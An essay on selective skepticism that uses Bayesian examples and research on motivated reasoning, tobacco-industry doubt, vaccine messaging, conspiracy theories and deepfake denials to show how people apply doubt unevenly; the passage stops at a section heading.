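Someone who allows a 1 percent chance that she is dreaming should be slightly less sure of everything she believes about the world around her, including what she would like to be true. In arguments, people often apply this kind of doubt to one claim only. Vera shows her brother Marek the police figures for the new bypass, which suggest it has reduced accidents in their town. "You can't really know that," says Marek. "Figures can be wrong." He then tells her that the bypass has ruined the high street, citing the eleven empty shops he has counted.

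Marek's objection is an example of selective skepticism, which means doubting one claim for a reason that counts equally against other claims the doubter accepts. Local skepticism, by contrast, is doubt about one subject for reasons specific to it. If Marek had pointed out that the police changed how they recorded accidents in the year the bypass opened, he would have been a local skeptic about the figures, and Vera would have had to answer him.

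### General or special?

Vera can reply to Marek with a dilemma:

1. Marek's reason for doubting the accident figures is either general or special to those figures.
2. If it is general, it counts equally against his own count of the shops, so he should trust that less too.
3. If it is special to the accident figures, he has to say what is wrong with them.
4. So he must either lower his confidence in both claims or give a reason for doubting only hers.

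"Figures can be wrong" is a general reason. People miscount shops, and some of the empty ones may have closed before the bypass opened. If Marek accepts that his doubt is general, he can no longer use it to win the argument, because his own claim loses as much support as Vera's. If he says it is special, he has to give the kind of reason that the default-and-challenge model requires of any challenger.

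The dilemma does not refute the radical skeptic, who accepts that her doubt is general. A Pyrrhonian would have doubted the empty shops too and had no opinion about the bypass to defend. But few people who say "you can't really know that" are Pyrrhonians. Leslie Stephen observed in 1893, in an essay quoted in Edge's *The skepticism of believers*, that so-called skeptics hold most ordinary beliefs as firmly as their opponents do. The Edge piece goes further and describes skepticism as a weapon people use for their beliefs or interests. That is too sweeping, since a scientist who repeats her experiment because she distrusts a result she hoped for is also being skeptical.

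The dilemma also does not show that Vera is right about the bypass. Marek is inconsistent, but the police figures could still be wrong.

### Isolated demands for rigor

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor*, illustrates the fault with the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who supposedly held that nobody can step into the same river twice, because it is always changing. The philosopher John Perry had imagined someone claiming Heraclitus's ox on the ground that it had changed since he bought it and was no longer the same animal. Perry expected Heraclitus to quickly find an everyday notion of sameness that was good enough for owning oxen. Alexander makes Heraclitus a cattle rustler in the Old West, who tells ranchers that the cows are not theirs because nothing stays the same, but still expects the bank to give him back the money he deposited. Alexander objects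 that this Heraclitus "only applies his new theory when he wants other people's cows". He has no objection to a Heraclitus who gives up all his property, or who keeps it but feels less attached to it.

Another of Alexander's characters, the Science Czar, doubts selectively in a way that is harder to spot. Some economists find that a minimum wage helps the economy, and their result would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the wage had no effect. The Czar tells them to come back when that figure is below 1 percent. Five years later they do, and he complains that they have found only a correlation. Governments then split their countries in half for a decade to run a randomized trial, which also favors the minimum wage. Now the Czar worries that other teams may have had different results and not published them. These are all serious objections, and Alexander sympathizes with them. But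 when someone finds a slight, statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction in six Ohio restaurants, the Czar declares the debate over.

You can find the Czar's mistake only by comparing what he rejects with what he accepts, not by examining his objections one at a time. So very high standards are not suspicious in themselves. Alexander does not object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the mathematics behind IQ, because Shalizi holds everything else to the same standard. Alexander suggests testing an argument on a control case. If someone offered him a Bayesian argument for the truth of the Gospels, he would check whether it worked equally well for Mormonism.

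In *The Proper Use of Humility*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) describes a creationist who asks who can really know whether evolution is correct, and tells biologists to be more humble. Yudkowsky calls this kind of humility "a fully general excuse not to believe something". *Fully General Counterargument*, an entry on LessWrong, the website he founded, defines the related term as an argument that someone can use to discount any conclusion they don't like. The entry's example is telling people that they believe something only because of a cognitive bias. Everyone has biases, so you can say this to anyone who disagrees with you. *List of Fully General Counterarguments* points out that people may use such arguments without noticing. One item on the list is the thought that your opponent is too clever for you to argue with. If you always thought this, the best arguments would be the easiest for you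 to dismiss.

Yudkowsky compares two students taking a math test. One checks her answers because she might have made a mistake. The other, who wants to go home and play video games, reasons that he can't be certain however often he checks, so he doesn't check at all. A specific doubt usually gives a person something to do, such as adding up a column again. Marek's doubt about figures in general doesn't lead him to find out how the police count accidents.

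People can also misuse the charge of an isolated demand. Any two claims differ in some way, and someone who has no evidence can always complain that nobody asks for so much evidence for other claims. Marek might say that he saw the empty shops himself, while the accident figures passed through several offices before Vera read them. That is a reason to doubt her figures in particular, and she should consider how much it matters.

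### What a fair discount does

Suppose a source has a 0.8 probability of reporting that the bypass reduced accidents if it did, and a 0.04 probability if it didn't. The report is then 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes's rule, someone who started with even odds should now have odds of 20 to 1, or about 95 percent confidence, that the claim is true.

Now allow a 10 percent chance that the source is just noise, and would have given this report half the time whether or not the claim is true. The two probabilities become:

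If the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.086

The ratio falls from 20 to about 9 because the possibility of noise more than doubles the chance of getting the report when the claim is false. Even so, confidence falls only from 95 to 90 percent. To leave Vera with no opinion about the bypass, Marek would have to show that her source is almost certainly noise, not just that it might be.

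Suppose a separate source of the same quality reports that the bypass did *not* reduce accidents. Someone who started with even odds could treat the two reports in several ways.

| Treatment of the two reports | Odds that the bypass reduced accidents | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust both fully | 20 to 20 | 50% |
| Discount both | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Discount only the unfavorable report | 20 to 9 | 69% |
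| Dismiss the unfavorable report entirely | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Applying the discount to both reports favors neither side, but applying it to only one makes balanced evidence look unbalanced. The effect also builds up: someone who sees five such pairs of independent reports, and always discounts the unfavorable one, will end up with odds of about 56 to 1, or more than 98 percent confidence, although the evidence was balanced. She may never notice, because each time she made only the reasonable point that a source has a 10 percent chance of being unreliable.

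Alexander describes people who get excited about a new study finding that some mineral cures cancer, even though twenty earlier experiments found that it doesn't. They say that ninety percent of medical studies are wrong, so all twenty could be worthless. Alexander replies that the new study could be the worthless one. If each of the 21 studies has a 90 percent chance of being noise and is otherwise as good as the report about the bypass, the two probabilities are then 0.53 and 0.454. Their ratio is only 1.167, so each study is nearly useless alone. But one of the twenty cancels the new study, and the other nineteen together give odds of 1.167 to the 19th power, or about 19 to 1, against the mineral working. Someone who started out undecided should still be about 95 percent sure that it doesn't work.

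This calculation assumes that any errors in the studies were independent. If all twenty laboratories had bought their pills from the same supplier, and it had sent the wrong mineral, we could learn almost nothing about the right one from their results. That would be a reason to doubt these studies in particular, but someone would have to show that there was such a supplier.

### When standards should differ

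People are often right to demand more evidence for one claim than for another. You might be 95 percent sure that a mushroom is edible. That is enough to label a photograph of it, but not to eat it. If poisoning yourself would be 1,000 times as bad as throwing away a good mushroom, you should eat it only if the chance that it is edible is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." High stakes affect what you should do with the mushroom, but they don't change your evidence. You are still 95 percent sure, so it would be a mistake to say you have no idea whether it is edible.

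It is also a mistake to consider the harm from only one kind of error. Gardiner, in *Banal Skepticism and the Errors of Doubt* (2021), argues that people do this when they hear rape accusations. A student in Gardiner's seminar said he was reluctant to believe them because the accused person could go to prison. Gardiner pointed out that he was not on the jury, and he protested that he could be. He was applying the standard for a criminal conviction to an ordinary conversation, in which his belief would not send anyone to prison. Gardiner adds that many doubters overlook the harm of disbelieving a true accusation. Refusing to believe someone can do more harm than throwing away a mushroom that might be poisonous.

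A claim that was improbable to begin with also needs more evidence. The report that raised your confidence from 50 to 95 percent would raise it from 0.1 percent to only about 2 percent. You can therefore believe your neighbor when he says he saw a cat in the garden, and doubt him when he says he saw a ghost, without a double standard.

But some improbable claims are easy to believe. Gardiner notes that if someone tells us that ticket 796240 won the lottery, we usually accept it, and takes this as a sign that we respond to how farfetched a claim is rather than how improbable. Another explanation comes from Bayes's rule. Suppose there are a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99 percent of the time and otherwise prints one of the other numbers at random. This ticket was very unlikely to win, but a misprint was also very unlikely to produce this particular number,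 so the probability that the paper is right is still 99 percent. By contrast, people have often reported seeing ghosts when they had not.

A poor record is another good reason for higher standards. If half of a laboratory's past results turned out to be noise, a 10 percent allowance for noise is too small. With a 50 percent allowance, the ratio of 20 falls to about 2.4, and a new result should raise your confidence from 50 percent to only 71 percent. The same allowance has to apply to the laboratory's results that you welcome.

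Gardiner also offers a way to decide which possible errors deserve attention. Like Anne in Klein's example, a birdwatcher named Bertha thinks she is looking at a robin. She must be able to rule out a thrush or a sparrow, but she can normally ignore the possibility of a hologram or a disguised sparrow. Her evidence will always leave some possibility of error open. The red breast rules out an ordinary sparrow but not a dyed one. Inventing a story that fits all the evidence but makes the claim false is therefore no achievement, although Gardiner suggests that it can feel like solving a puzzle.

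In one of Gardiner's cases, five women accuse a celebrity of sexual violence, and one of them sues him. They describe strikingly similar assaults and testify that they had not met before they approached investigators. The jurors find for the celebrity because the women might secretly be friends who made up the story for money. Old photographs of the women together would have given the jurors a reason to consider this. Without any such evidence, they could have dismissed fifty women on the same grounds.

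Gardiner suggests that a possible error deserves attention if it is a normal source of mistakes or if there is evidence for it. That evidence can be another person's opinion. If an experienced local birdwatcher tells Bertha that the bird is a disguised sparrow, she can no longer ignore the possibility.

### When informed people disagree

Bryan Frances bases a form of skepticism on disagreement with experts. In an example from *Skepticism Comes Alive* (Frances 2005), you are walking through a forest with a tree expert and say that a certain tree is a fir. She tells you that spruces and hemlocks look the same as firs from where you are standing, and that many of them are nearby. Even if the tree is a fir, you don't know that it is. Baron Reed's 2006 review, *Scepticism Comes Alive*, explains that it would be presumptuous to keep your belief when an expert challenges it.

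The main example in Frances (2005), *When a Skeptical Hypothesis Is Live*, is a student named Jo, who learned as a child that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Frances asks us to pretend that scientists were sharply divided about this. Most accepted the meteorite explanation, but some of the best favored a solar flare or a series of supervolcanoes, and had decent evidence. Jo finds out about the dispute at university and keeps her belief, which is true. Frances argues that she still doesn't know that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, because she can't rule out the other explanations and nobody has ruled them out for her.

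Frances calls a hypothesis "live" if experts have examined it for years and a significant number of respected ones think, based on several independent kinds of evidence, that it is true or as likely as any alternative. They must also have reached this opinion responsibly, so a few cranks or hired dissenters would not be enough. The brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is not live, because nobody can test it, it seems irrelevant to ordinary claims, and nobody has any positive reason to think it true. Jo therefore has to worry about the supervolcano hypothesis even if she may ignore the vat hypothesis. This standard treats the two hypotheses differently for a good reason, and it doesn't favor one side of the dispute. A classmate who thinks supervolcanoes killed the dinosaurs can't rule out the meteorite, so he doesn't know what killed them either.

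Frances then applies the same reasoning to color. Many color scientists, and some philosophers, hold that ordinary objects have no color and that color exists only in our perception. If this view is live, Frances argues, then people who are aware of it and cannot refute it don't know that fire engines are red, even if fire engines are red. Frances's father, who has never heard of the view, may still know that they are red. To explain this, Frances pretends that warrant comes in units and that knowledge requires 1,000 of them. A person who has seen plenty of fire engines has 1,200. Someone who has also read the color scientists has the same 1,200 minus 400, which leaves 800. Frances thinks that the balance of considerations favors this argument but presents it as a paradox, adding that only the foolish would take sides so early.

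It is unclear what a hypothesis's being live adds to the argument. If it matters simply because experts hold the view, Frances's principle could undermine itself, since many experts on knowledge could reject it, and by that principle most of us would then not know that it is true. If it matters because experts usually have good reasons for their views, then it is the reasons that matter, and counting experts is only a way of estimating how good those reasons are. This second answer is more plausible. It explains why Jo should be cautious about the geology, which she cannot judge for herself, and it gives her a reason to ask what the color scientists' evidence is before she gives up her belief that fire engines are red. Frances would point out that looking at a fire engine won't help, because it would look red on either theory. But Frances allows that people who lose this knowledge still know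 how fire engines look and can treat them as red in everyday life.

### The tired detective

These uneven standards all depend on the idea that we should yield to a doubt if and only if there are good grounds for it. In *Deferring to Doubt*, Miriam Schoenfield (2022) argues that someone whose only aim is to believe what is true cannot justify this policy.

In Schoenfield's main example, you are a detective with two suspects for a jewel theft, and you start out thinking each is equally likely to be guilty. After hours of studying photographs and cracking codes, you conclude late at night that Lucy did it. You are right, and you assessed the evidence correctly. But your partner, Alex, reminds you that late at night you are always very confident but do no better than chance. Many philosophers think you should go back to a credence of 0.5.

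If you set aside your trust in induction, nothing you have left supports your belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, just as nothing supports Lucy's guilt once the detective sets aside her late-night reasoning. Yet hardly anyone stops expecting the sunrise. David Christensen and Katia Vavova have proposed that we can treat the two cases differently because the detective has a good independent reason to think she made a mistake, while a person who sets aside induction only lacks an independent reason to think she is right.

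Schoenfield asks how the detective could use this rule when deciding what to believe. If she still relies on her reasoning about the photographs and codes, she has excellent evidence that Lucy is guilty. She should then conclude that this was one of the nights when she got it right, and returning to 0.5 would look like throwing away evidence. If she has stopped relying on that reasoning, she has two suspects and no reason to prefer either, so she is already at 0.5. The distinction between having a reason to think that she is wrong and lacking a reason to think that she is right doesn't help her decide in either case. The same is true of someone wondering whether to give up her belief about the sunrise. There is no neutral position from which to choose, because at any moment a person either relies on a piece of reasoning or doesn't. Schoenfield concludes that yielding to doubt happens to us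 and that we can't decide to do it by thinking about what is true.

Schoenfield leaves open whether Christensen and Vavova's rule correctly describes what is rational. An engineer could have a good reason to build a robot that behaves much as the rule requires. If she is sending it to Mars and knows it calculates badly when its battery is low, she should program it to discard calculations it made on a low battery. She should not program it to discard everything it has stored about the Earth whenever it can't prove those things from scratch. Perhaps evolution shaped our doubts in a similar way. But as Schoenfield points out, we can find this reassuring only if we already trust induction and believe in the external world.

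The argument assumes that ordinary updating by Bayes's rule would not bring the detective all the way back to 0.5. Schoenfield defends this assumption elsewhere and admits that it is crucial and not at all obvious. The argument also applies only to doubt in which people set aside their own reasoning. It does not apply when someone learns that a laboratory has a poor record or that a neighbor dyes sparrows, because that is ordinary evidence, like the clouds that make you think there will be no picnic. So Vera can still ask Marek for special grounds. The argument causes more trouble for people who tell their opponents that they are too tired or biased to think straight.

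Those people may hope to benefit from the permissive view that Schoenfield draws from the argument, which lets you keep or give up your belief in cases like the detective's. But someone who says "you can't really know that" to end a debate usually means that the other person *must* give up the belief, which the permissive view doesn't require. Alex, unlike the detective, has not gone through the evidence. For her, the detective's confidence is just a report from a source that is right half the time, so she should remain undecided. Most of us are in Alex's position when we hear each other's conclusions.

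### Telling local from selective skepticism

In practice, a few questions can help to tell whether someone's skepticism is local or selective:

1. What is the reason for the doubt, and which other claims does it count against?
2. Has the doubter become less confident of those claims too, including whatever she believes instead?
3. Is the doubt in proportion to the reason for it?
4. What evidence would remove the doubt, and would she still accept it if someone produced it?

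Virginia Heffernan once published a column called "Why I'm a creationist". Scientific American's *Want good reasons to be a Creationist?*, a reply on its former blog network, finds little coherent argument in the column, but takes one of her complaints to be that science sometimes relies on long chains of inference. Weather forecasts and medical diagnoses rely on them too, so it is selective to use the complaint against evolution alone. Creationism has the same problem, since anyone who learns about the origin of life from an ancient text has to work out what its words meant, whether scribes copied them correctly, and how the writer could have known. Long chains do justify some doubt. If each of ten steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 90 percent. We should then be about 90 percent confident in the conclusion,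 which is no reason to prefer a rival theory. It is also hard to see what evidence could satisfy someone with this complaint, because interpreting any new fossil would take more inferences.

By contrast, someone might doubt a political expert's prediction that a certain government will fall within five years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions about world politics and found that, on average, they did about as well as chance and much worse than simple statistical extrapolation. This is a reason to doubt the expert's forecasts, but not her statement about who is in the cabinet now. The doubter is a local skeptic if she also distrusts the forecasts she likes and would listen to someone who had been right about several hundred earlier predictions. She could still become a selective skeptic by deciding that she might as well trust her own prediction because the experts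 are so bad at this. Tetlock's results give her no reason to do so, since the undergraduates he tested did worse than the experts.

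## How does selective doubt work in real disputes?

Marek may not realize he is applying two standards. The accident figures may simply look weak to him and his own count of the shops strong. Psychologists have tested whether people see evidence this way by giving them the same information with either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Other researchers have studied people who supply doubts for others to use, often to protect a product or a politician.

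### A strip that never changed color

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each student put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited for it to turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed color. According to Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, students who hoped to see green stared at the strip much longer before they accepted the result.

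Ditto and Lopez also found that students who got bad news were more likely to repeat the test. They thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and they rated the test less accurate. In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering facts about him. If they disliked him, they stopped after a few cards, but if they liked him, they kept looking for something good.

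Ditto and Lopez called this motivated skepticism, which means examining a claim more critically because you don't want it to be true. The students' doubts about the test were reasonable, but an irregular week could also distort a favorable result, and the students who got good news thought of fewer such problems.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in politics. In two studies, with 126 and 136 participants, people read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The researchers asked participants to be even-handed, but they still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger and spent a few seconds longer on those they disagreed with, largely to think of objections. When they could choose what to read by its source, they picked like-minded sources 70 to 75 percent of the time. Many ended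 up with more extreme views than they started with, especially those who knew most about politics.

Later research supports the finding about ratings better than the finding about extreme views. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments in which people judged closely matched information that either suited their politics or didn't. The average correlation between suiting a person's politics and getting a better rating was 0.245. This means that a random person shown information that suited their politics would give a higher rating than a random person shown the other version about 64 percent of the time. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased.

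Guess and Coppock (2020) tested whether contrary evidence hardens people's views in three large survey experiments. They found that people moved slightly toward the evidence instead. *Confronting core issues* reports two studies modeled on Taber and Lodge's, in which a language model helped identify each participant's most strongly held views. After reading arguments on both sides, participants did not become more extreme in their views and, if anything, became slightly less certain. The arguments were brief and mild, though, so harsher ones might have had a different effect.

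### Are these people biased or only surprised?

Most people expect to be healthy, so a bad test result is surprising as well as unwelcome. Surprise alone can justify closer scrutiny. Suppose a doctor is 95 percent sure that a medicine works, and she reads about a new trial of it. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the trial is sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 20 percent chance that it is worthless, in which case its answer is a coin toss. Bayes's rule gives these results:

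| What the trial reports | Chance that the trial is worthless | Chance that the medicine works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 95% |
| The medicine works | 12% | 99% |
| The medicine does not work | 71% | 68% |

Even if the doctor has no stake in the medicine, she should think much worse of the trial if it contradicts her. So rating unwelcome evidence poorly does not prove that wishes are distorting someone's judgment. But the doctor also has to lower her confidence in the medicine from 95 to 68 percent, so someone who dismisses the trial and stays at 95 percent has not followed the same reasoning.

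She also has a good reason to look for more evidence after a surprise. Suppose you are 70 percent sure of something and get evidence that doubles the odds for or against it. Supporting evidence makes you about 82 percent sure, and one more fact will probably not change what you do. Contrary evidence leaves you about 54 percent sure, and the next fact could easily decide the matter. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) generalizes this in a mathematical model. People in the model whose beliefs are not too extreme will pay more for further information after evidence against their beliefs than after evidence in their favor, even though they have no preference about which answer is true.

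Several researchers think that psychologists have overstated how much people's wishes shape their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that motivated reasoning explains the evidence about climate opinions no better than the possibility that people want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. Dan Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, argues that experiments can't demonstrate motivated reasoning just by showing that people keep their opinions after reading contrary information, because someone with strong earlier evidence might reasonably do so.

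Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, tried to separate the two explanations in four experiments with 4,010 participants. Some judged the quality of a study's methods before learning its results, and others judged it afterward. People who knew the results rated unwelcome studies lower than people with similar politics who had judged them blind. They were less inclined to overrate welcome studies. This comparison is not decisive, because the doctor would also think worse of a trial after seeing a surprising result. A later analysis of the experiments, *Of preferences and priors*, gives better evidence. It finds that what participants wanted to be true and what they already believed each biased their judgments independently.

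*The Fake News Effect* (2020) used a design that removes the influence of earlier beliefs. Participants first estimated a politically sensitive number, such as a crime figure, choosing a value they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They were then told that the true number was higher or lower than their estimate, and had to judge whether the message was more likely to come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because participants thought higher and lower were equally likely, they had reason to expect either message equally often from either source, so the message gave them no information about its source. But they trusted messages more when the messages suited their party. Surprise cannot explain this, because both messages were equally surprising.

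People also lower their standards for welcome claims. In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) found that people would count an anecdote, or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence if they liked its conclusion. Strong earlier beliefs may justify distrusting a surprising study, but they do not make a neighbor's story a good substitute for one. Jettinghoff also found that many people thought it acceptable for goals other than accuracy, especially moral ones, to influence factual beliefs. Those who disapproved of social and emotional influences showed no self-serving bias in some of the experiments, but even people committed to following the evidence counted anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral motive.

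Together, these experiments suggest that people's wishes make them doubt unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence, although part of what Ditto, Lopez, Taber and Lodge observed was probably a reasonable response to surprise. The bias is also modest enough that contrary evidence usually still has some effect.

### Doubt as a product

People can also spread doubts they do not share. In 1954, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking causes lung cancer, and that the statistics linking the two could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. They also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They had no proof of this, but they asked readers to accept it while demanding proof of harm.

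Fifteen years later, an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson explained the strategy in a memorandum. "Doubt is our product," the executive wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and establish a controversy. By then, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A smoker who wants to go on smoking has a motive to find the evidence inconclusive, so the industry only had to give him a respectable reason to do so, without showing that the Surgeon General was wrong.

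The industry's experts accepted less strict proof when forming their own opinions. Three British tobacco industry scientists who visited American companies and laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer, at least in the sense of starting a chain of events that ends in it. The strictest proof would have required researchers to make randomly chosen people smoke for decades, which no one could have done. The industry said cigarettes were safe without waiting for a comparable experiment.

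In a 2009 article, Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee defined denialism as using rhetoric to create the appearance of a debate where there is none. One of the five common features they listed was demanding more than research can deliver. For example, some people who deny climate change complain that there are no accurate temperature records from before the thermometer was invented. Researchers estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings, ice and sediment. People who reject these estimates often claim that the Middle Ages were as warm as today, which they could know only from the same kinds of evidence.

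Another of Diethelm and McKee's examples is a standard for "good epidemiological practice" that Philip Morris promoted. Under this standard, a study would not count as strong evidence of harm unless it found that an exposure more than doubled the risk. Small effects are easier to produce by mistake, which is a reason for caution, but this threshold would have excluded causes of up to half of the cases among exposed people, because an exposure that exactly doubles a risk is responsible for half of them. It would have excluded passive smoking, which raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter. The standard also set no comparable requirement for studies that found no harm, even if they were too small to detect an increase of that size.

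Until November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that vaccines do not cause autism. That month, the agency changed the page to say that this was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change.

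No study can rule out every possible effect, however small. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues studied 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the autism rate of those who hadn't, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.85 to 1.02. These results make an increase of more than 2 percent unlikely. A larger study could narrow the margin, but never to zero. Someone who wants the possibility excluded completely can therefore reject any number of studies.

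The CDC page also gave a special reason for doubt. Researchers had studied the measles vaccine much more than some others, and a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to decide whether the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. That is a good reason to study those vaccines. In July 2025, Danish researchers published a study of 1.2 million children that found no increase in autism with greater exposure to the aluminum salts in early childhood vaccines. Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, but it refused.

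His department had used a different standard two months before the CDC changed its page. In September 2025, the department warned pregnant women about acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, because some studies had found an association with autism. The Food and Drug Administration told doctors that no one had established that the drug causes autism. The department therefore issued a warning based on an association that might not be causal, but did not accept a large study that found no association as enough to reassure parents about a vaccine. A warning can reasonably require less evidence than a reassurance if the only serious risk is wrongly calling something safe, but frightening parents away from vaccines is also dangerous, and three people in the United States died of measles in 2025.

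It is hard to measure how much doubt such messages create. In an experiment reported in *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation*, people who read a message denying climate change scored 2.96 on a scale of climate skepticism, compared with 2.66 for people who read about a volcano. This small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, came from a single message, while the tobacco companies repeated theirs for decades.

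The psychiatrist Joe Pierre argues in a 2025 book that people are vulnerable to disinformation more through mistrust than gullibility. In *Machinery of Misbelief*, a review of the book, Aftab (2025) explains that some of this mistrust comes from real institutional failures, but that political actors have also spread it deliberately. Aftab compares Pierre with the philosopher Dan Williams, who thinks that completely fabricated stories are fairly rare and reach only a small part of society, and that misinformation is often a symptom of existing distrust. Both could be right about different cases, since a campaign against experts will work better on people whom experts have already let down.

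### How much a conspiracy theorist has to distrust

In 1999, the philosopher Brian Keeley argued that maintaining a conspiracy theory can require distrust of more and more sources. Suppose someone thinks the United States faked the moon landings. At first, he needs to distrust only NASA. But the Soviet Union, which had good reason to expose a fraud, accepted the landings as real. Geologists in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back, and observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors on the moon. To keep his theory, he must suppose that all these people are lying or have been fooled. Eventually he distrusts so many people and institutions that he has little reason to believe any evidence he didn't gather himself, including the photographs he cites as signs of fakery.

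Keeley did not think this shows that all conspiracy theories are false. The Watergate conspiracy was real, and journalists, courts and Congress exposed it. His argument applies to theories that still lack good evidence after years, and whose supporters explain each failure by adding more conspirators. It also depends on how many people would have to be involved. A few officials might keep a secret for a long time, so a theory about them need not lead to distrust of everyone. In a country where the government controls the courts, newspapers and universities, distrusting all of them may be reasonable.

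Some conspiracy theorists avoid Keeley's problem by not putting forward a theory. They say only that "we can't rule it out". Fraser, in *Epistemic FOMO*, compares them with Descartes, who refused to accept that his experience guaranteed what it seemed to show. A birth certificate appears to show that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, but someone could have forged it. Fraser thinks the similarity ends there, because Descartes would give up many true beliefs to avoid false ones, whereas the conspiracy theorist is afraid of missing a truth and doesn't much mind being wrong.

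Fraser argues that the fear of missing truths is not obviously irrational. Given a choice between no beliefs and a set of 100 false beliefs and 101 true ones, Fraser would choose the second. But a general fear of missing truths cannot explain why someone picks one theory over its rivals. If Obama was born in Hawaii, a person who denies it is missing a truth too. Political loyalty more likely explains which truth people are afraid to miss.

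Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found that correlations between belief in contradictory conspiracy theories come largely from people who disbelieve both. Psychologists had earlier taken such correlations as evidence that believers will accept almost any alternative to the official account. In a 2012 study of 137 students, those who gave higher ratings to the theory that Princess Diana had faked her death also gave higher ratings to the theory that someone had murdered her. Fraser points out that many of the theories in the study had average ratings below 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 3 meant "somewhat disagree", so a student could score above average on both theories while rejecting both.

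Better evidence comes from experiments on how people who believe conspiracy theories judge sources. Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein reported in 2018 that people with a stronger general tendency to suspect conspiracies found powerful sources less credible and powerless sources more credible, whereas a consistent skeptic would have trusted both less. Other studies have found that believers in conspiracy theories are more likely to believe in the paranormal and to find depth in meaningless sentences that a computer assembled from impressive words. So on average they seem to be skeptical of official accounts but not of claims in general.

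Many people who believe conspiracy theories still respond to evidence. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 believers explain their reasons to an AI chatbot, which answered with specific facts. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A person who distrusted every source would have had no reason to believe the chatbot. The participants may have needed a response to the particular evidence that had persuaded them, which a general appeal to trust the experts does not provide.

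### When someone calls a real recording a fake

A politician can now dismiss a genuine recording by saying that AI made it. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, denying real events becomes easier. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

Lawyers for Tesla tried a form of selective doubt in 2023. The family of a man who had died in a Tesla while using its driver-assistance system wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on how safe the system was. The lawyers replied that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), so they could not confirm that the recordings were genuine. They did not show that anyone had tampered with these recordings. The judge rejected the argument because it would allow any famous person to avoid responsibility for what they had really said.

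In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. White House staff had already told reporters it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Donald Trump said AI had probably generated the video. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

In a 2024 paper, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals in which politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. These false claims increased support for the politician and worked better than apologizing or saying nothing. They helped whether they stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore or blamed the politician's opponents.

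The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed when participants saw a video of it. Schiff and colleagues did their experiments before anyone could produce a convincing video by typing a description. If people come to trust video no more than text, the same denials may work against video too.

People already have trouble recognizing AI-made images. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported on an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people judged whether images were real, about 287,000 times in total. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Suppose you are right 62 percent of the time with both real and fake images, and 5 percent of the images you see are fake. If an image looks fake to you, the chance that it is fake rises only from 5 to about 8 percent. "It looks like AI to me" is therefore a weak reason to reject a picture,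 and people can easily apply it only to pictures they dislike.

Specific warnings do not fully protect people from fakes either. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt after being warned that it was fake, including some who believed the warning. Pantazi and colleagues had found a similar effect with false crime reports.

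As fakes become more common, it is reasonable to trust all recordings somewhat less, including those that embarrass an opponent. People can check a particular recording by looking for the original file, film from another camera, or witnesses who were there. A politician who says a video is fake could help by saying where he was at the time.

### Warnings that lower trust in true news

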